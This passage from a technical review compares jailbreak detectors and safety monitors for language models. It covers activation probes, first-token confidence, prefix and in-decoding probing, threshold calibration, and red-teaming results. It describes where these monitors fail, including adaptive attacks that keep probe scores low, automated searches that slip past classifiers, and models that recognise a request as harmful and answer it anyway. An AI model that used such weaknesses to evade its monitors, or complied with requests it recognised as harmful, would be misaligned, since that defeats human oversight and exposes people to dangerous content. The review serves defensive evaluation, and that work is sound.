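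It also divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This can change which of two prompts looks more confident. In Chen and colleagues' example, prompt A gives three possible tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1, and prompt B gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 73% for A and 79% for B. At a temperature of 2, they are 62% and 58%. The higher temperature shifts probability from the top token to the alternatives, and B has two reasonable alternatives while A has one.

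However, jailbreaks do not always lower the model's confidence in its first token. When Chen and colleagues used first-token confidence alone to detect AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna 13B, the AUROC was 0.05 because the model was nearly always more confident on the attacks than on harmless prompts. The full method raised the AUROC to 0.94. Across six models, the full method's AUROC for AutoDAN ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, so its performance depends heavily on the model. An operator needs the model's scores for the first token but not its activations, and can apply the threshold before the user receives anything.

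Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare how likely the model is to begin with a refusal or with an agreement. Before deployment, a search finds five openings of each kind that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The score for a new prompt x is

s(x) = average log-probability of the refusal openings − average log-probability of the agreement openings,

where each opening's log-probability is an average over its tokens. If the refusals average −1.2 and the agreements −3.5, the score is 2.3. A prompt with a score above the threshold counts as harmful.

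The model only calculates how probable these openings are, without writing them, and it can reuse its stored calculations for the prompt. This reuse cut the time for the check from between 24 and 246 milliseconds to between 3 and 15 milliseconds on eight models. Yang and colleagues call the method "black-box" because it doesn't use activations, but it needs a service that reports the probability of text the operator chooses, which a rented model may not offer.

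On Qwen3 8B, which works through a problem before answering, hand-written openings gave an AUROC of 0.30, worse than guessing. The openings found by the search, some of them strange fragments that a person would be unlikely to choose, raised it to 0.84.

Yang and colleagues report that Prefix Probing is about as accurate as specialised guards. On Qwen2.5 72B, its F1 averaged 86.1 over five test sets, compared with 85.6 for the best guards. It was weaker on WildGuardTest, the only set chosen to test resistance to attacks and so the most relevant to jailbreak detection, where it scored 81.5 and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 89.7.

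Prefix Probing also beat FJD in every comparison, but Yang and colleagues ran FJD at a temperature of 1. That setting leaves the logits unchanged, so they tested FJD without temperature scaling, one of its two main steps.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models refuse requests that they classify as harmful. They gave each model harmful prompts from a public moderation dataset and asked whether each prompt was unsafe. Separately, they had the model answer the same prompts normally, and an automated judge rated the answers. For about 5% of the harmful prompts, the model classified the prompt as unsafe but still gave a harmful answer.

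These were mostly ordinary harmful prompts, so the share could be much higher for jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues conclude that operators need an explicit detector and can't rely on the model to act on what it recognises.

The finding also suggests a possible weakness in Yang and colleagues' own detector, Prefix Probing, which measures how likely the model is to refuse. When a jailbreak succeeds, the model is about to comply, so it may give refusals a low probability even if it has internally identified the request as harmful. Yang and colleagues don't report how the detector scored the 5%, so the size of the problem is unknown. The three activation-based detectors in Karne's test likewise did worse on requests that the model answered.

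### Checking while the model writes

Models sometimes give a harmful answer and then add a warning about it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the model still detects the harm while it generates the answer. Their method, SafeProbing, is meant to make that detection show earlier.

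At randomly chosen points in the answer, the system makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds "Note that this is". It then measures how strongly the model expects the next words to be "illegal and unethical". If those words consist of m tokens, d₁ to d_m, the loss is

L = −(1/m) × Σ log P(dᵢ | the text so far and the earlier tokens), summed over i = 1 to m.

A lower loss means that the model assigns the warning a higher probability. The system stops the answer if L falls below 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. The user never receives the added words.

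Zhao and colleagues improved the signal by training a copy of the model on a small set of harmful and harmless answers. The original model writes the answer, and the tuned copy checks it. Because the copy has different parameters, it probably has to process the exchange separately. If so, SafeProbing reuses much less of the original model's computation than a linear probe does.

The timing of the checks made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that failed to obtain a harmful answer. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that builds up its own collection of strategies.

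| When the system checks | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7 | 15.2 |
| Only after the full answer | 28.8 | 86.9 |
| At 5% of the tokens | 93.1 | 98.8 |
| At 20% of the tokens | 96.0 | 99.0 |

On Qwen, checking at the end of the answer was almost useless because the signal was strongest just after the harmful passage and faded as the answer continued. Even if harmful meaning is visible inside a model, a detector may have to check for it at the right moment.

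SafeProbing stopped an average of 95.1% of jailbreak attempts on Qwen and 98.2% on Mistral across seven attacks. It also refused some of XSTest's 250 safe questions that sound alarming: 18 on Qwen (about 7%) and 11 on Mistral (about 4%). The attackers had not adapted their prompts to SafeProbing.

The methods need different kinds of access and act at different times:

| Method | Signal | Access needed | When it acts |
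|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weighted sum of activations | Activations | Before or during the answer |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | Activations | Before |
| SALLIE | Share of malicious neighbours | Activations | Before |
| MTK | Ranks of harmless neighbours across layers | Activations | Before |
| GradSafe | Gradients for an agreeable reply | Parameters and gradients | Before |
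| FJD | Confidence in the first token | Scores for the first token | Before |
| Prefix Probing | Probability of set openings | Probabilities of chosen text | Before |
| SafeProbing | Probability of a set warning | Next-token probabilities and a tuned copy | During |

### How Anthropic trained its probe

Anthropic's linear probe is the first stage of the cascade that cut its screening costs. Cunningham and colleagues trained the research version on Claude Sonnet 4. At each token t, it joins the activations from every layer into one long list, ψₜ, and calculates

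zₜ = W · ψₜ + b,

where W contains one weight for each activation. The formula given earlier converts zₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, and in a system that checks every token, one mistake can cut off a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

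Suppose one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the other 15 score −2. The high score alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −1.375, which means about 20%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the probability would be 88%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. After each token, the system combines the new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the moving average in training because the simple window already worked well.

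The training labels created another difficulty because each one applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless question about laboratory equipment, but only one might go on to ask for a weapon. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to give the shared question a 50% probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving most of the weight to the tokens that the probe itself finds most suspicious:

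weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), summed over all positions s in the exchange.

The setting τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and they set it to 1. The penalty at each token is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probe's probability of harm. A made-up exchange with three positions shows the effect:

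| Position | Averaged score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −3 | 0.2% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| End | 3 | 99.7% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Simple average | | | 2.37 | 1.04 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.06 | 3.04 |

Suppose the probe scores the opening of an exchange as harmless and the end as harmful. If the exchange turns out to be harmful, both scores are right, but a simple average would still penalise the probe heavily for the opening. The weighted average hardly penalises it. If the whole exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted average penalises it almost in full. This weighting suits a system in which one flag stops the rest of the answer.

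A larger text classifier, built from Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the probe's training exchanges with probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. Yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more data didn't improve it.

### The cost of the probe

To estimate the cost, Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example and assume that it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for every activation, so each token requires

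2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations,

or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact dimensions. If Gemma had twice as many layers and twice as many activations in each, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, less than 1/5,000 of what the classifier needs. By the same approximation, Gemma needs 54 billion operations per token, so the probe without the doubling adds less than a thousandth of a percent to that total.

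There is therefore good evidence that linear probes can read the signals with almost no extra arithmetic. This estimate leaves out the work of training a new probe for each model and of moving activations from every layer to where the probe runs.

### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

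The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used activations from all layers. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse with fewer layers, without the averaging, or without the weighted loss. This is a strong result for a detector that takes so little computation, but the test used existing exchanges, so nobody could revise an attack after the probe caught it.

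The probe's scores on attacks were also less correlated with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Detectors that make different mistakes can correct one another, and averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

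One suggested explanation is that the probe uses signals that complement those of the text classifiers. Another possible explanation is that the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were built from two other models. Comparing the probe's mistakes with those of a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 could show how much the activations themselves contribute.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many more. The probe may have flagged more because it partly detects the subject of a conversation as well as its harmfulness. In a cascade, flagging a harmless request usually just sends it to the second stage, but a probe that refused requests by itself could be a nuisance to chemists and biologists.

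### The 2025 experiments with cheaper monitors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that compared probes with another way of reusing the protected model's computations, one that takes slightly more compute. The researchers reused every layer except the last, and trained a second version of the last layer to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The original last layer still produced the answers.

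They trained their monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 inputs from people who had attacked Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Unlike the later probe, these monitors examined only the prompt.

For each monitor, the researchers measured the true-positive rate at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much influence as the range from 1% to 10%. For choosing a detector to deploy, this is more useful than ordinary AUROC. They then compared each monitor with separate classifiers of different sizes:

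| Monitor | Added computation, % of the protected model's | Separate classifier with similar results, % |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1 | Worse than one at 0.6 |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between 2 and 9 |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Between 2 and 9 |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25 | Slightly better than one at 25 |

The compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real dimensions of its models secret. The retrained layer performed as well as a separate classifier that used about six times as much computation. Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

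The retrained layers did better on the unfamiliar test prompts than expected from their results on data like the training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the large model's activations help the monitor generalise. The result is some of the better evidence for the claim about meaning, because the test included disguises that were not in the monitors' training data.

The two probes that needed the least compute differed only in how they combined the tokens. One averaged over the whole prompt, which can hide a short dangerous passage in a long text, just as a perplexity filter can miss a short odd string. The better probe gave each token a score between 0 and 1, kept a moving average in which the newest token counted for half, and used the highest value that average reached. If the average starts at 0, token scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 would give averages of 0.05, 0.475 and about 0.69,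 so the final score would be about 0.69 however much harmless text followed.

None of the attackers whose prompts appear in the test knew about these monitors. They had attacked Claude 3.5 models behind other classifiers, while the monitors used Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is already trying to manipulate.

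Anthropic later claimed, by contrast, that activations are hard to manipulate. The claim has some logic, because an attacker who hides a request's meaning from the probe may also spoil the answer. But the probe checks only one weighted sum of the activations, so the attacker has to change only that sum. Neither the 2025 experiments nor Anthropic's summary of the newer system separately tests how hard this is.

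## How well internal detectors hold up

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published a test of four internal detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) on four open models. They used twelve families of published jailbreaks and included a windowed perplexity filter for comparison.

The threshold formula given at the start comes from this study, but the full version has one more term:

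τ(R, C) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R), for all x in C.

As before, C is the sample of harmless prompts and α is the false-positive budget. R is the detector's reference data, either the stored examples it compares prompts with or the labelled examples used to train it. Changing C moves only the threshold, whereas changing R can change the scores and, as a result, the threshold.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

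Tehabsim and colleagues first set α to 5% and used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, as C. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. The detectors flagged these percentages:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
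| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

A sample of 200 gives an imprecise threshold, so chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. MTK also flagged fewer real users' prompts when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the small sample doesn't explain the high rates. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, at least for MTK and the probe, which also have other Dolly prompts among their harmless reference examples. A threshold based on Dolly is therefore too low for real traffic.

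Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Of 42 GCG attacks on Llama 2, it caught 39 with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the ToxicChat one. MTK's designers had reported catching 95% of GCG attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, also measured on Dolly. Their figure seems to be correct for Dolly, but the same threshold would flag nearly a quarter of real users' prompts.

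At a stricter budget of 1%, set on real users' prompts, the average detection rates were:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear probe | 36.3 | 41.6 | 28.6 | 18.8 |
| GradSafe | 22.0 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 26.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

No internal detector averaged more than 41.6%. The linear probe, the simplest of the four, did best on three of the models. HiddenDetect did worse than the perplexity filter on three models. MTK's 36.9% on Vicuna overstates its performance, because its false-positive rate there was 2.0%, twice the allowed rate.

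### A high AUROC with almost no detections

On Llama 3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962, the highest in the study, and the linear probe had 0.938. But at the 1% budget, the probe caught more than twice as many attacks as MTK, with slightly fewer false alarms, so an operator choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse detector.

The SAA attack family, which combines a fixed template with a string of tokens found by automatic search, shows how this can happen. On Llama 3, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but at the threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, it detected only 0.2% of the SAA prompts. Suppose every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks.

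On Llama 2, the SAA scores lay in a narrow band near the threshold. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. That increase would add 22,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a detection rate below 20% despite an AUROC of at least 0.85.

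The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama 3 and 11.2% on Llama 2. When they removed the searched string but kept the request, the rates rose to 96.9% and 93.5%. This weakens the claim that harmful meaning stays visible in the activations when the wording changes. The activations may still have contained that meaning, but MTK's score no longer reflected it.

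Windowed perplexity, which uses only the surface text, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget, but only 25.2% on Vicuna. The string that SAA finds by search is unusual enough for this filter to detect, but the filter did poorly on fluent attacks and caught an average of only 12% to 25% across all attack families at the 5% budget.

### Changing the reference examples

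MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test, and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. These are the detection rates at the 5% setting, in percent, averaged over three versions of the collection:

| Model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like examples | Other families: original | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like examples |
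|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised SAA detection from almost nothing to 100%, but detection of the other attack families fell by six or seven points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families was no worse than in the control. On Mistral, it fell to under 10%. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to measure detection of all the old ones again.

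Chance differences between collections also affect detection. With the test prompts held fixed, redrawing the reference examples moved SAA detection on Mistral anywhere from 0% to 100%. MTK's released code determines the draw with a particular random seed for each model. Compared with about 50 other runs, these seeds gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. If the models are independent, seeds picked without regard to results would all land in the top two about once in 400,000 tries. The released settings are therefore closer to a best case than a typical one, though Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about the reason.

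They also looked at why MTK missed SAA. On the three models where MTK did badly, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples among their close neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK flags prompts that take an unusual path through the layers, which doesn't necessarily mean they are malicious. On Llama 2, three formatting errors in the malicious examples affected SAA prompts' scores but contributed little to the low detection rate at the threshold.

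GradSafe also depends on its reference examples. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested GradSafe on violations of regulations and found that it did no better than chance with its original safety examples, but beat every deployed guard in the comparison when given 16 pairs of examples about compliance. The method can adapt quickly to a new subject, but someone has to know in advance which subject the examples should cover.

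The November study is limited to models that have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old. It used modified versions of GradSafe on three of the four models and of HiddenDetect on all four, so its tables don't fairly rank the original methods. It also counts attack prompts whether or not they would have produced anything dangerous. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked harmful, only three met a stricter test of practical harm, so many of the missed attacks may have been harmless. However, the low detection rates are more worrying because nobody tailored an attack to the detectors.

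### When the model changes

A well-chosen threshold can become wrong when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes, set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model with a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, which covered 16 public updates, and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

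AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the attacks still rank above the harmless prompts, but more of the harmless ones cross a fixed threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-positive rate to 15%. Anyone who monitored only AUROC would have missed the change. The rate moved this much in eight of nine comparisons in the first half of the study, but in only three of nine in the second. The reason for the difference is unclear because the halves used different kinds of update and different prompt formats.

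The false-positive rate is easy to restore. Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. But the operator has to keep attacks out of the stored prompts. If ten of 1,000 are high-scoring attacks, they fill the top 1%, and the new threshold passes nearly everything that scores below them. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

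### Long inputs

Google's Gemini models can take in about a million tokens at once, far more than most detectors' training prompts contain. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harmful requests placed in or around very large amounts of code. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short harmful requests as stories, and checked automatically that the model's answers were still harmful. Two of the rows below show results for ordinary Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. All figures are percentages.

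| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Story versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
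| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 41.8 |

The first probe fails because it averages across tokens, and hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the harmful request. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but this one was trained only on short prompts and still missed most of the long attacks.

Using the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution but gives the detector many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of being flagged. A linear probe that takes the highest moving average, a design from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

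Two remedies worked better. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive because the stored activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. It did nearly as well on long inputs after training only on short ones. Long inputs were also a problem for Flash Lite, which reads text and missed more than half of the attacks.

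The story versions are a better test of whether probes detect meaning. The windowed probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain short attacks, but the probe missed twice as many of the stories as Flash did. Flash also flagged more harmless security questions (14.1%, compared with 6.7% for the probe), so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, changing the wording weakened the probe at least as much as it weakened a classifier that reads text. On jailbreaks that used well-known public methods, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The probe did better on those jailbreaks than on the same kind of request in plain form, so it may partly be detecting signs of a familiar jailbreak.

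Anthropic's tests of its probe on stored attacks provide little evidence about this problem, because Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens.

### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers who know how an internal detector works can change the signals it reads. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, such attacks got past four earlier detectors most of the time, but the paper's own detector, MTK, still caught most of them.

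MTK's result is less reassuring than it looks because its threshold in that test also came from 200 harmless Dolly prompts. On the two models tested, Llama 2 and Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues found that Dolly thresholds made MTK flag 23.6% and 25.2% of real users' prompts. A threshold fit for real traffic would be higher, and the adapted attacks would more easily stay below it, though nobody has measured how many would.

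Kramár and colleagues at Google state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, although their findings informed the probes that the company now uses in Gemini.

### Why customers of closed models can't install one

A company that pays to use Claude, GPT or Gemini receives text but not the model's activations, so it can't run a probe on them. Some services also report the probabilities of likely tokens, which might support a method such as FJD, but these are a small part of what the model computes.

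The customer could instead pass each prompt through an open model and read that model's activations, which amounts to running a separate guard. The two main arguments for internal detectors are that they add almost no computation and that they read the signals of the model at risk. Neither applies here, because this method requires an extra model run and reads the open model, which may process the prompt differently from the rented one.

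A provider can run the detector for its customers, as Anthropic and Google do, but the provider then chooses the forbidden subjects and the threshold. Anthropic's published probe screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would be no use to the publisher in the earlier example, whose assistant must not reveal the murderer in a novel. Customers of closed models have to enforce their own rules with text-based checks unless the provider offers to train a probe for them.

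### The probe and classifier together

The strongest result for internal signals comes from a system that doesn't depend on them alone. In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

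If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. A large probe score can therefore outweigh a small classifier score of the opposite sign.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this system with the same kind of red-teaming used on its predecessors. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

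One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of Anthropic's four systems. But one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the 0.0187 found for the oldest system, with its separate prompt and answer classifiers. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

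The evidence is better for the three exchange-based systems taken together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, though this calculation again treats attempts as independent, which they are not. All three systems read the prompt and answer together, but only the last one has the probe, so the result supports reading them together more than it supports the probe.

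Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one attack took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any of their other systems. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if each takes the same time on average. The red-teaming also doesn't rule out that a well-equipped attacker could succeed. The automated search in Zhu and colleagues' tests got at least 92% of its exchanges past Anthropic's exchange classifier.

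Nobody has published red-teaming of the probe by itself, so its share of this resistance is unknown. The nearest comparison is the two-stage system, which also had a second-stage classifier built from Haiku 4.5 but used a small text classifier instead of the probe. Red-teaming of that system found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At the same rate, the new system would have had between one and two, and it had one. Replacing the first classifier with a probe made no detectable difference to security and cut the added computation to an eighth. The protected model also changed, from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, which could hide a small gain or loss.

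On stored attacks, a probe that sent selected exchanges to the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Of these two gains, only the saving in computation is clearly due to the probe. If an attack keeps the probe's score too low for escalation, the exchange never reaches the classifier.

Whether the combination is also more secure than its parts depends on how often both fail on the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write this out for two detectors that judge the same prompts. If attacks get past the first with probability p₁ and past the second with probability p₂, then

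share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each detector misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 4% get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 12%. The relatively low correlation between the scores of Anthropic's probe and its text classifiers favours the combination, but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on old attacks that nobody had aimed at the probe.

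Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna 7B protected by seven defences, including a guard classifier and a probe on one of the model's middle layers. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts from an automated search that took account of it. The guard classifier provided most of the protection. It reduced the success of the same kind of search from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a second type of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts.

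These results don't carry over directly to Anthropic's system. Vicuna is an old and weakly defended model, and the probe read only one layer while the model processed the prompt. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and continues through the answer, so an attacker might find it harder to keep the score low throughout a useful reply. To find out, Anthropic could have participants attack the probe alone, the classifier alone and the two together, on the same model and at the same false-positive rate. The experiment would be large, because at the rate found for the production system, participants would need about two million attempts to find ten high-risk vulnerabilities.
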